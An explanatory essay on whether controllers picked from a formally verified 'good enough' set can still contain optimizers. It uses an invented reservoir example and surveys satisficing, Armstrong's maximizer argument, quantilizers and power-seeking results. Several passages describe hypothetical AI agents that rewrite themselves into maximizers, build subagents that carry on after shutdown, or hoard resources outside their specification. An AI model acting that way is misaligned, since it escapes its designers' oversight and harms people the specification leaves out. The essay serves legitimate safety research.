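# Do "good enough" verified controllers stay bounded if their policies can contain optimizers?

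## What is being asked, and about what kind of controller?

A controller is a system that observes a process and acts on it, as a thermostat acts on a boiler or an autopilot on an aircraft. It follows a policy, which is a rule that maps everything observed so far to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. Several AI safety research programmes aim to let powerful AI systems act in the world only if there is a proof that their policies are very unlikely to cause certain harms. For most tasks, many policies could meet this requirement, and a project that puts safety first can use any of them that does the job well enough.

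The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described a decision maker who forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to find, searches, and takes the first one that meets it. A maximizer instead takes the option with the highest expected score.

Satisficing appeals to people who worry about AI because a system with a modest target seems to have little use for extreme measures. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* states the old objection that an agent content with "good enough" has no reason to avoid building or becoming a maximizer. The objection does not obviously apply to policies picked from a verified set, because the engineers do the satisficing when they pick a policy, and that policy may or may not contain an optimizer.

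### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of these proposals. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of the environment. In the paper's formal version, it takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because some uncertainty has no agreed probabilities. For example, a model of a town's water use might give a range for tomorrow's demand without assigning probabilities to the values in it, so the policy has to be safe for all of them. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with human users or a whole economy, Dalrymple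 and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce the model.

The safety specification is a formal statement of which courses of events count as violations. It can refer to what happens in the world, which is why the approach needs a world model. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind a funding programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, points out that a condition on a system's inputs and outputs alone cannot express any physical kind of safety. A specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which can stand for the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude open-ended scores, on which a system could always do a little better, because they want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Their view of safety thus already includes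 a preference for "enough" over "as much as possible".

The verifier is the algorithm that computes or bounds that number. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make the system fail, is level 4. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. From here on, "behavioral guarantee" means a level 9 result, which is a proof that the probability of a violation is at most some small number ε in every world model considered, whatever computation produces the actions. Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that their approach does not depend on how developers made the AI system, and that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret what goes on inside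 it.

### The acceptable set

Write π for a policy, M for the set of world models considered, and τ for the performance bar, the minimum expected performance that a policy must reach. The acceptable set is then

Acc(ε, τ) = { π : P(violation | π, m) ≤ ε for every m in M, and E[performance | π] ≥ τ }

The set contains every policy that is safe enough in all the models and good enough at its task. In practice, the set is smaller than the one the formula defines, because it excludes safe policies for which nobody can find a proof.

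The safety condition has to hold in every model, including the pessimistic ones, while expected performance refers to ordinary circumstances. Dalrymple's programme thesis similarly asks for policies with safety guarantees over a finite period and high performance in typical situations. The thesis gives no value for τ, but it aims for a certified controller that outperforms uncertified ones, so the performance of whatever system is in use today would be one natural choice. A stricter project could also require policies to reach τ in every model, which would leave fewer policies to choose from.

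Decades earlier, Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* worked out the logic of such a set for a planner with a fixed work force and a fixed capacity for making steel. Finding the best plan within those limits is an optimization problem. If the planner asks only that the pay-off exceed some amount, that requirement becomes one more inequality alongside the limits on labour and steel, and the problem becomes a test of feasibility, which a plan can pass even if a better one exists.

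But a feasibility test does not rank the plans that pass it. Simon noted that someone who examines alternatives one at a time will take the first satisfactory one, and that there may be no theory to predict which one that will be. The formula for the acceptable set likewise has no rule for choosing among its members, and it has no term for how a policy computes its actions.

### A reservoir

Dalrymple and colleagues list water supply and dams among the infrastructure that guaranteed-safe systems could help secure. The example throughout will be an invented case of this kind.

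A town draws its water from a reservoir beside a river. Each morning, a controller reads the water level, the river's flow and the weather forecast. It sets how far to open the intake from the river and how much water to send to the town. The specification requires the level to stay between 10% and 90% of capacity for 30 days, and the engineers accept a violation probability of at most ε = 0.001 in every model of rainfall and demand that they consider. The performance bar requires the controller to meet at least τ = 95% of the town's demand on average. The specification does not cover the river's flow below the intake.

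The 30-day limit follows the same paper's suggestion that a developer can deploy a system for a fixed period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period also makes the proof easier.

Suppose two policies pass. One is a simple rule that opens the intake by a set amount when the reservoir drops below one level and closes it when the reservoir rises above another. It meets 96% of demand. The other is a planner that simulates thousands of schedules for the rest of the month every morning, scores each by the demand it would meet, and carries out the first day of the best one. It meets 99.9%. Water stored early in the month protects against a dry week later, while water left in the river adds nothing to the score. So the planner keeps the reservoir as full as it safely can, and in a month when the river carries little more than the town uses,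 it takes nearly all the river's water, leaving only the remainder for the farms and fish downstream.

Both policies belong to the acceptable set, and a more careful proof would not have revealed the difference between them. Under the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the world model must cover all effects relevant to the specification. If the specification omits the river, the engineers may leave it out of the world model too, and then no calculation in that model can show that the river has run dry.

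### What "bounded" can mean

People use "bounded" for at least three different properties of a planner, and the reservoir example shows that a controller can have one without the others.

- Violations are rare. The planner is bounded in this sense, and so is the simple rule. The behavioral guarantee delivers exactly this, as long as one of the world models considered is close enough to the truth.
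- Effects outside the specification are small. Here the simple rule does much better than the planner, but neither owes its result to the proof. The simple rule spares the river only because it happens to be a crude rule.
- Internal search is weak. Internal search is computation inside a controller that compares possible plans or actions by a score and acts on the result. The simple rule has none, and the planner does little else.

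Weak search and small side effects are different properties, though the planner has neither. Suppose an engineer runs the planner in advance on every situation that could arise, records its choices in a table, and deploys the table. The deployed controller only looks up entries and does no search, but the river runs just as dry. Now suppose the engineer instead keeps the planner and adds a rule that 40% of the flow must stay in the river. The search is as strong as before, but the harm downstream is much smaller.

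The answer to the title question therefore depends on which property the questioner cares about. A proof can settle whether violations are rare, but the size of the side effects depends on what the specification leaves out and which acceptable policy the engineers end up with. The specification could itself limit side effects. In the discussion under an earlier proposal by Dalrymple (davidad online), a commenter suggested that, for a toy task, one would want to prove something like the policy puts two strawberries on a plate "and has no other high-level effect". A clause like that would exclude the thirsty planner if someone could define "high-level effect" for a river valley.

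### Generating, checking and running

Much confusion about optimizers in verified systems comes from running three jobs together. Somebody or something has to generate candidate policies, check them, and run the one that passes. (Writing the world model and the specification comes before all of this.)

In Dalrymple's scheme, a training loop based on reinforcement learning produces a candidate controller by adapting a large pre-trained model into a network that is easier to verify. Another adapted model searches for a proof that the network meets the specification, in the form of a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The network does not control anything until the certificate passes this check. By design, both the training and the proof search involve powerful optimization.

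None of that makes the finished controller an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which is very good at keeping water in a bottle but is not an optimizer. The optimizer is the person who designed it by searching through possible tools for one that would do the job. Simon and three co-authors wanted a rule for a factory that faces fluctuating orders and can hold stock as a buffer, a problem similar to that of a reservoir. The calculation is very hard in general, but if all the costs are quadratic, the optimal rule is a linear formula. The optimization happens once, on paper, and afterwards a clerk could run the factory's schedule with some multiplication and addition.

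The reverse can also happen. Engineers who try candidates in no particular order and stop at the first that passes are satisficing in Simon's sense, but that candidate may be the planner. "Good enough" then describes how the engineers chose the controller, which still picks the highest-scoring schedule every morning.

One piece of software can also do more than one of these jobs. One method in Dalrymple's thesis is a controller with a built-in verifier fast enough to check actions in real time. The thesis also calls for a backup policy that takes over when verification of the main policy fails. The backup gives up some performance for stronger guarantees.

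### Where an optimizer could sit

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this standard, the reservoir planner is an optimizer, but the lookup table copied from it is not. An optimizing subprocess is any optimizer that a policy contains, calls, trains or builds, and a policy could end up with one in several ways.

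The designers may have built the optimizer into the policy, as with the reservoir planner. Its search is a visible part of the program, and an engineer chose to score plans by the demand they meet. Such a solver can even help with safety. Dalrymple and colleagues note that automated planners can produce plans that both reach a goal and satisfy a formal safety specification.

A neural network may also learn to search without anyone programming it to. Suppose the engineers train a network to run the reservoir and reward it for meeting demand. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well, which it could do by computing something like the planner's comparison of schedules. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls such a learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer. Training produces its objective, which may differ from the reward the engineers chose, and the safety properties of the training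 process may not carry over to it.

Finally, a controller may create an agent while it runs. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that *Safeguarded AI* has largely replaced, describes a deployed top-level policy that works at a high level of abstraction and hands detailed tasks to other policies. Each of these has a narrow task and a very short time to do it. At the reservoir, the main controller might set up a separate program to run the pumps for an afternoon. It would also supply that program's reward function, so the score that the new agent pursues would come from a policy and not directly from an engineer.

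## Why would an agent content with "good enough" build a maximizer?

*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an October 2011 post on the forum LessWrong by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, concerns a single agent that can rewrite its own code. Engineers who pick a controller from a verified set are in a different position, so it matters which steps of the argument need an agent that can change itself.

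### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's agent makes paperclips. Its utility U is the number of paperclips, and its target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it is content. It does not turn more of the world into paperclips or keep recounting the ten.

The agent still has to reach 9 somehow, and one way is to become a maximizer. Armstrong supports this with an inequality. In slightly tidier notation, with E for expected value, it reads:

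E[U | a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

In the same situation, with the same knowledge and abilities as a satisficer, a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U. The satisficer sometimes makes a different decision with lower expected U. Armstrong allows an exception for worlds in which other agents punish maximizers specifically for being maximizers. The exception is narrow because a maximizer that expected people to resist a power grab would account for that and lie low.

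Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its target. A maximizer in its place would do at least as well. If the satisficer already edits its own code, becoming a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self may be less work than carrying it out. Armstrong concludes that unless programmers find very good criteria for banning this move, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

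The inequality does not support a conclusion that strong. It shows that a maximizer meets every threshold a satisficer meets, but not that the satisficer gains anything from exceeding its threshold by a wide margin. It also has no term for effort.

### Yudkowsky's pink car

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, developed the argument on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In the article *Mild optimization*, someone asks an AI to paint one car pink. The AI should paint the car and stop, but it is hard to write that down as a goal.

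One attempt gives the AI a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. But the AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Its expected utility equals its probability of success, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability to one with 0.999. If a slightly better plan is always available for one more erg of energy, the AI will use all the energy it can reach. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes the same point about an agent that only wants ten paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains that such an agent always gains more from making more certain that it has ten than from stopping. A 0–1 utility function limits what counts as success, but the agent still maximizes its probability of success.

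One of Armstrong's readers proposed penalizing any surplus, so that the agent would want nine paperclips and no more. Others pointed out in reply that this agent would devote a lot of resources to making sure the count was exactly nine.

Setting a minimum expected utility avoids this trap. If the AI may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can paint the car and stop. But Yudkowsky writes that a policy with a 0.99999999 probability of success also meets this threshold, however extreme its measures. The threshold also lets the AI do worse than it could. Arbital's *Other-izing*, a page about finding a better rule than maximizing or satisficing, gives the example of mixing a policy worth 0.98 with a worthless one. If the AI follows the worthless policy 3% of the time, its expected utility is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.951, which still passes.

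Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it can approve a successor that follows it too, and reflectively stable if the agent approves only such successors. *Reflective stability* gives the example of maximizing paperclips, which is stable because a paperclip maximizer builds only other paperclip maximizers. A satisficer with a bar of 0.95 approves any successor that it expects to reach 0.95. Its rule is consistent because the successor can be another satisficer, but it is not stable because the successor can also be a maximizer.

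The same looseness affects the agent's parts. Even an agent that never rewrites itself has to rank options at many points in its thinking, and at each of them, as Arbital notes, it is just as easy to take the top option as to take a random good one. A system can therefore satisfice as a whole while some of its components maximize. This version of the argument needs no self-modification, which makes it the one closest to a controller with a solver inside. (Yudkowsky mentions quantilizers, which sample at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of options, as a possible step towards a stable alternative.)

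Readers of this debate often merge three claims. Armstrong's title implies that satisficers prefer to become maximizers. Yudkowsky's account of stability requires only that they are indifferent to becoming maximizers. Armstrong's remark about the easier way is a claim about effort, that building a maximizer may be the easiest way to reach the "good enough" threshold. Each claim can be true when the others are false.

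### Do satisficers prefer to become maximizers?

The most natural objection is that a satisfied agent has no motive to change, as several readers argued under Armstrong's post. Suppose the paperclip agent already expects 9 paperclips and would expect a million if it became a maximizer. Both numbers meet its threshold, and under its rule the larger one is no better.

Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the agent's target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. If staying the same were always enough, the agent would never get anything done. This fairly describes an agent that has not yet met its target. Such an agent has to act, but it could also meet the target by making some paperclips itself.

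An example shows a real preference for becoming a maximizer only if the satisficer has no other way to reach its target. A reader called BruceyB found such an example, and Armstrong added it to the post. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

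Sally knows she would accept the 9, since it meets her target. So before the toss, she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 if she stays as she is. As a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10, so she would expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Only becoming a maximizer raises her expected value to her target, so she rewrites herself as one.

In this game, Sally strictly prefers the change only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a target of 8.5, she can stay as she is. With a target of 9.5, neither version of her can reach it, and the rule gives her no reason to pick one over the other.

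It also depends on Sally judging one decision at a time. If she could commit before the toss to turning down the first prize, that plan would be worth 9 and she would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that chooses whole plans already behaves like a maximizer. That is true in this game when the target is 9, because only the best plan reaches it. With a target of 8.5, both plans pass, and as another reader noted, the agent still breaks ties in its original way.

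Armstrong later used cases like Sally's to argue against Yudkowsky's classification. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* claims that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximizers. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a satisficer approves another satisficer whenever it expects that successor to reach the bar. It can expect this in many situations, though not on Sally's game show.

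Armstrong also tried to define an agent that aims to stay satisfied, to give it a reason to avoid risky changes. If such an agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or switch itself off once it reaches that level, because it then can't learn anything that would lower its expected utility.

### Are they indifferent?

Armstrong set out the case for indifference most clearly in a post from 2017, *Agents that don't become maximisers*. It treats a satisficer as an agent that scores each policy with a step function g. The score g(E[U]) is 1 if the expected utility reaches the bar and 0 if it does not. A maximizer picks policy p over policy q when E[U | p] > E[U | q]. Because a step function never goes down as its input rises, it follows that

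g(E[U | p]) ≥ g(E[U | q])

A satisficer may therefore always choose the policy a maximizer would. But the inequality is now weak rather than strict, so when both policies meet the threshold, the satisficer may equally choose q. With a threshold of 9, policies worth 9, 12 and a million all score 1.

This holds for every satisficer of this kind, without any assumption about game shows or the effort of writing code. It also applies to choices that look reckless. A satisficer may choose either a sure 20 paperclips or a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none, because both expected values are above 9, though one reader expected it to choose the sure 20. Another reader pointed out that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would also be acceptable, because its expected value is 10.

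Many people use "satisficer" to mean a different agent, one for which paperclips beyond the ninth have no value. This agent maximizes the expected value of min(paperclips, 9). It values the sure 20 paperclips at 9 and the 90% gamble at only 8.1, so it has a reason not to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would gamble. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. That is correct, and it means the agent has the same problem as the pink car, which pursues ever smaller gains in certainty.

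A satisficer is indifferent among options that are good enough, so its rule doesn't determine which one it picks. A reader observed in 2011 that a satisficing agent "isn't well-defined" when it has two ways to reach its goal. Maximizers can face ties too, but exact ties between best options are rare, while a low bar can leave a satisficer with thousands of acceptable options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) has the satisficer choose at random among acceptable options, so with a bar of 3 and outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, it picks each of the first two with probability one half. With this kind of random choice, the chance of ending up with a maximizer depends on how many of the acceptable options are maximizers.

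### Is a maximizer the easiest way to the bar?

The claim about effort is older than Armstrong's post. Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence*, an essay about machines that people can switch off, warned that a machine might build other machines or subcontract its work, and that these helpers might carry on after it had stopped. A comment under Armstrong's post connected the two. On that view, the problem is mainly that building a resource-gathering maximizer is often a simple and effective way to satisfice, and less that satisficers want to become maximizers.

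Suppose an agent takes whichever acceptable option needs the least work. Whether that means building a maximizer depends on the task. The agent can bend nine paperclips by hand in an hour, or it can spend ten hours writing a program that plans and runs paperclip production as well as possible. If it needs nine paperclips, it will bend wire. If it needs nine million, bending them by hand would take a million hours, and writing the program is far easier. The program takes roughly the same work to write in both cases, so a maximizer becomes attractive when the task is big. It also becomes attractive when someone has already written most of the program.

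Some readers replied to Armstrong that a satisficer avoids maximizing because maximizing uses up resources. They proposed a utility of p − c, where p is the number of paperclips and c is the resources spent searching for a good plan. But this changes the subject, as the philosopher Chris Tucker's distinction between two characters in *How to Think About Satisficing* shows. Suzy turns down the better option because the good enough one already gives her what she wants. Mary wants as much good as she can get, and she turns down the better option only when taking it would mean giving up something else she cares about.

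The agent with utility p − c is like Mary, and costs may restrain it less than supporters of this design hope. Suppose an hour of work subtracts as much utility as one paperclip adds. Spending an hour bending nine paperclips by hand then yields a net utility of 8. If the program takes ten hours to write and would go on to make a million paperclips at no further cost, it yields 999,990. The agent therefore builds the maximizer, even though an agent that only wanted to do the least work would have bent the wire by hand.

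### Undefined behavior and limited satisficers

By March 2015, Armstrong thought the main problem was that a satisficer's behavior is undefined, rather than its supposed wish to become a maximizer. In Armstrong's illustration, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it within a minute by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button. It could also turn itself into a maximizer of paperclips, or of almost anything else, as long as the button still gets pressed. Or it could send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these meet the target. The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to do the minimum, although people imagine that it will.

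Later that month, Armstrong tried to spell out what people expect. *Defining a limited satisficer* lists conditions for an agent that pursues a goal u without making huge changes to the world. Among other things, the agent

- would not effectively help a u-maximizer;
- would not effectively resist an agent that tries to make u as small as possible;
- would not have large impacts for small gains in u;
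- would matter so little to agents with other goals that they would gain almost nothing by reprogramming it or bargaining with it.

The condition about helping a u-maximizer rules out the move Armstrong had described in 2011. None of the four conditions follows from having a target, so a designer has to add each one, and they can even conflict with pursuing the target. A reader objected that an ordinary satisficer would use everything it had against an opponent that kept it below its target. Armstrong agreed that this was the behavior to avoid, and wanted the target to depend on how hard it is to reach.

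Another reader offered a simpler repair, arguing that a full description of a satisficer includes a function that scores solutions, a minimum acceptable score, and the order in which the agent considers solutions. The agent takes the first one that passes. If it starts with solutions that take little effort and have few side effects, and works up to those with a lot of both, an agent that has to dim a room will try the curtains long before it considers launching a satellite to block the sun.

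This is close to Simon's original picture, in which the order of search decides the outcome, and it makes the agent's safety depend almost entirely on that order. A perfect ordering would itself require the agent to solve an optimization problem, finding the acceptable solution with the least effort and harm, so the reader suggested an order that is only roughly right. Ordering by effort alone would not be enough. If "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" take about the same work, the agent may do whichever its search finds first. Armstrong accepted this point, which was raised in a further comment, and wanted to penalize the extra harm directly.

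Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, later proposed a construction in which maximizers with other goals help determine what the limited agent is like. One commenter took this to mean that the design process would push u towards its maximum while barely changing the other goals. On that reading, the remedy itself involves maximization and depends on getting the constraint right.

A later paper, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), fills the gap in a more controlled way. It replaces the single score with several quantities and requires the agent to bring their expected totals into a chosen set. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each defines such a set. The paper's planning algorithm guarantees the result in a finite model of the environment that never returns to an earlier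 state. Many actions would usually meet the requirement, so the designer can favor cautious ones. The set can also have an upper limit, as in Armstrong's own "doubly bounded" satisficer, which keeps expected utility between two values.

### Which claim applies to a verified set?

The acceptable set imposes two conditions, a safety limit and a performance bar, but Armstrong's inequality covers only one utility function. A reader objected in 2011 that an agent that wants enough of several things may reject a maximizer of one of them, because the maximizer could ruin the others. Armstrong answered that two bars can be combined into one. If the agent needs E[U₁] > N₁ and E[U₂] > N₂, it can define U₃ as the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ and require E[U₃] > 0.

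The reduction does not always work. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two bars the agent misses, and the agent ends up 1 below that bar and 3 above the other. On average it is 1 above each bar, so it passes both tests. But its smaller margin is −1 whichever way the coin lands, so it fails the combined test.

The reader's objection is partly right for the reservoir, because the safety condition excludes some maximizers. A planner that optimized only for meeting demand might let the level fall below 10% to get the town through a dry week, and it would fail verification despite its excellent performance. But a planner that searches for the highest-scoring schedule among the safe ones meets the engineers' criterion, as does the simple rule.

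The claim about indifference therefore still holds, and it requires neither an agent with desires nor code that rewrites itself. The claim about preference does not carry over, because the engineers judge whole policies. Like a Sally who can commit to a plan before the toss, they never have to accept a maximizer merely to make up for bad decisions later. Whether a maximizer is the easiest way to meet the bar is an empirical question. For a verified set, the answer depends on which acceptable policies the engineers, or their training process, find first.

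## Does the performance bar decide what kind of policy is chosen?

At a bar of 95%, both the simple rule and the planner pass, so which one runs the reservoir depends on what generates the candidates. An engineer who writes rules by hand and starts with the easy ones will submit the simple rule, see it pass and stop. With the same bar and verifier, a training run that rewards networks for meeting demand may produce something like the planner as its first candidate.

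A high enough performance bar determines what kind of policy is chosen. The simple rule meets 96% of demand, so a 97% bar excludes it and leaves only the planner. At lower bars, the odds of choosing each kind of policy depend on how common it is among the candidates, and a short calculation bounds these odds.

### Drawing candidates from a trusted source

Suppose the engineers trust a source of random candidate policies, called the base distribution. Let p be the probability that a policy from this source contains dangerous internal search, meaning search that would cause serious harm of a kind the safety specification does not cover. Let a be the probability that a policy from this source belongs to the acceptable set. The engineers draw and check policies one at a time and deploy the first that passes.

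The deployed policy is then a random draw from the acceptable part of the base distribution, so

P(dangerous | acceptable) = P(dangerous and acceptable) / P(acceptable) ≤ p / a

The inequality holds because policies that are both dangerous and acceptable cannot be more common than dangerous policies overall. The ratio p/a is also the expected number of dangerous policies the engineers draw, since they need 1/a draws on average to find a policy that passes. The policy they deploy is one of those draws, so the chance that it is dangerous can't exceed p/a.

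If one policy in 10,000 is dangerous, then p = 0.0001, and the bound depends on a as follows.

| Share of policies that pass (a) | Draws needed on average | Upper limit on the chance of deploying a dangerous policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100%, which is no information |

If a fifth of all policies pass the performance bar, selection makes a dangerous policy at most five times as likely as in the base distribution. If only one in 10,000 passes, every passing policy could be dangerous.

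The behavioral guarantee holds in every row of the table. The ratio p/a concerns harm the specification leaves out, such as the dry riverbed below the intake.

### Why a higher bar weakens the bound

Raising τ does not change the base distribution, so p stays the same. But fewer policies pass, so a falls and p/a rises.

Suppose the base distribution yields 10,000 policies, one of them dangerous. Of these, 2,000 pass a performance bar of 95%, ten pass at 99%, and only one passes at 99.9%. If the dangerous policy is also the best performer, each increase in the bar removes only harmless policies, and the one that passes at 99.9% is the dangerous one.

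The bound is a worst case, so the true risk can be lower. Raising the bar would make the selection safer if the dangerous policies performed badly, because they would fail at a modest bar. But people worry about internal search largely because it makes policies perform well, so a higher bar tends to favor policies like the planner.

Stricter safety conditions, such as a lower ε or a proof that must cover more models of rainfall, also reduce a. This weakens the bound p/a as much as a higher performance bar does, but it may lower the true risk. A proof about a rule with two water levels is probably easier to find than one about a program that runs thousands of simulations every morning. If so, verification removes a larger share of searching policies than of other policies.

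To use the bound, the engineers need both *a* and *p*. They can estimate *a* by counting how many candidates pass, but *p* is much harder to estimate. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.0001, they would have to inspect about 30,000 policies without finding a dangerous one, and they would need a reliable way to recognize dangerous search.

Bounding the expected cost of harm avoids the need to recognize search. Let c ≥ 0 be the cost of the harm a policy does outside the specification, and let a be the fraction of policies from the base distribution that pass the bar. Selection makes no policy more than 1/a times as likely, so the expected cost also grows by a factor of at most 1/a. Suppose policies from the base distribution cause an average of €1,000 of downstream damage per month. The selected policy then causes at most €5,000 per month on average if a fifth of them pass, and at most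 €1 million if one in a thousand passes.

### Fixing the share instead of the bar

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule with a similar bound that does not depend on the difficulty of the task. Her rule, called a quantilizer, ranks the options in a trusted base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, which the designer chooses in advance. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the base distribution has probability p of producing a dangerous choice, the quantilizer's probability is therefore at most p/q. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.1, that limit is 0.1%.

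Taylor's main theorem limits a quantilizer's expected cost. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The designer does not need to know what the costs are, only that the base distribution keeps them low. Taylor also proved that quantilizing yields the highest expected utility of any rule that stays within the same limit. *When to use quantilization* notes that imitation is the special case q = 1, in which the agent copies the base distribution. Maximization, at the other extreme, has no such guarantee.

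A performance bar fixes how good the result must be and lets the risk vary, while a quantilizer fixes the factor by which the risk can grow and lets the performance vary. Engineers could combine the two by requiring in advance that at least one policy in ten pass the bar. If fewer pass, they lower the bar or look for a better source of candidates instead of drawing until something passes. This keeps the bound at or below p/0.1, although the town may have to accept a less capable controller.

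MIRI points out that maximizing is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize, which is relevant to the old objection that an agent might build a maximizer. A quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximizer if that move is rare in the base distribution. But if half the policies in the base distribution call a maximizer, the top tenth that a quantilizer might sample from can consist entirely of such policies.

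Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the reservoir controller picked each morning's action from the top 10% of ordinary actions, the factor of 10 could apply again every day. After 30 days, some sequences of actions could be up to 10³⁰ times as likely as they would be without this selection. Choosing a whole policy once avoids this. If the engineers choose a new policy every month, the monthly risks add up instead of multiplying, so the chance of at least one dangerous choice in a year is at most 12p/q.

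Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary options tend to be either very good or very bad. The base distribution then already has a high expected cost, though its benefits may offset it. Limiting the quantilizer to 10 times that expected cost doesn't ensure a good outcome, because the benefits aren't guaranteed to grow with the cost.

### What would a trusted base distribution look like?

For single actions, MIRI suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it. A suitable base distribution over policies is harder to find. Engineers must be able to sample from it, acceptable policies must be reasonably common in it, and dangerous ones must be far rarer. Several obvious candidates fail at least one of these requirements.

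- **Random settings of the simple rule.** The engineers vary the water levels at which the intake opens and closes. None of these policies searches, so p is zero. Many may reach a bar of 95%, but at 99% there may be nothing left to choose from.
- **Controllers that human engineers would write.** These perform better, but engineers write planners too. If a third of the policies are planners like the thirsty one, p is one third and the bound is useless.
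- **Neural networks with random weights.** Hardly any would keep a reservoir within its limits for 30 days, so a is close to zero.
- **Random programs, with short ones more likely.** A search procedure can be short, because it works out the details of its behavior as it runs instead of storing them. Favoring short programs could therefore make p larger.
- **Networks trained to imitate the reservoir's human operators.** This comes closest to the human-weighted distribution. But the operators plan ahead, and a network that copies them well may have to do some planning of its own.

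Imitation still has an advantage in the cost version of the bound. If the operators' records show little damage downstream and the networks behave like the operators, the expected cost is low whether or not the networks plan. But the engineers would have to trust that the networks still behave like the operators in droughts the records don't cover.

### Why random choice is not enough

An alternative to finding a trusted distribution is to choose at random among all the acceptable options. Dima and colleagues consider this a useful safety measure in its own right, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. In terms of the bound, their argument assumes that p is small when every option is equally likely.

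Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli give a reason to doubt that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

The random satisficer has a bar of 3. Under two of the six assignments, death is worth 0 and the satisficer always survives. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits both meet the bar, so it survives half the time. It is therefore never more likely to die than to survive under any assignment. A maximizer survives under four assignments and dies under two. The bar doesn't change the average survival rate over all six assignments, which is two thirds for both agents because two of the three outcomes require survival.

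The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger one that contains n copies of it. A copy is a set of outcomes that could trade places with the small set without changing the overall list of options. Among the ways to reassign any given utilities across the outcomes, those that make the larger set more likely outnumber those that make the smaller set more likely by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli proved this for maximizers, for satisficers that choose at random, and even for agents that minimize utility. It also holds for quantilizers whose base distribution weights every option equally. Outcomes that require an agent to stay alive or keep resources tend to form the larger set, since an agent with more resources can reach more outcomes.

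The reservoir has the same structure. A full reservoir allows far more patterns of supply over the next month than a nearly empty one. A pattern chosen at random will therefore usually need a lot of stored water, and the controller will draw heavily on the river to provide it. With equal weights, p is large, so p/a gives no protection.

The theorem describes a tendency across reassigned utilities, which may not hold for the particular score that the town's engineers wrote. The theorem also requires a decision procedure that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its score. This excludes a controller that always does the same thing, and the simple rule comes close to that. But Turner and Tadepalli treat this flexibility as a property of the training process, and a useful training process can produce controllers for many different goals.

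Unlike the performance bar, the safety specification can help here. If it required 40% of the flow to stay in the river, it would rule out many of the outcomes that depend on hoarding before anyone chose at random, and the set that had been larger might no longer be the larger one.

### When training supplies the candidates

In practice, the candidate policies will probably come from training, as in Dalrymple's scheme. Training pushes performance up rather than drawing policies from a trusted distribution and stopping once one meets the bar. The engineers then apply the bar to the policies that training produces.

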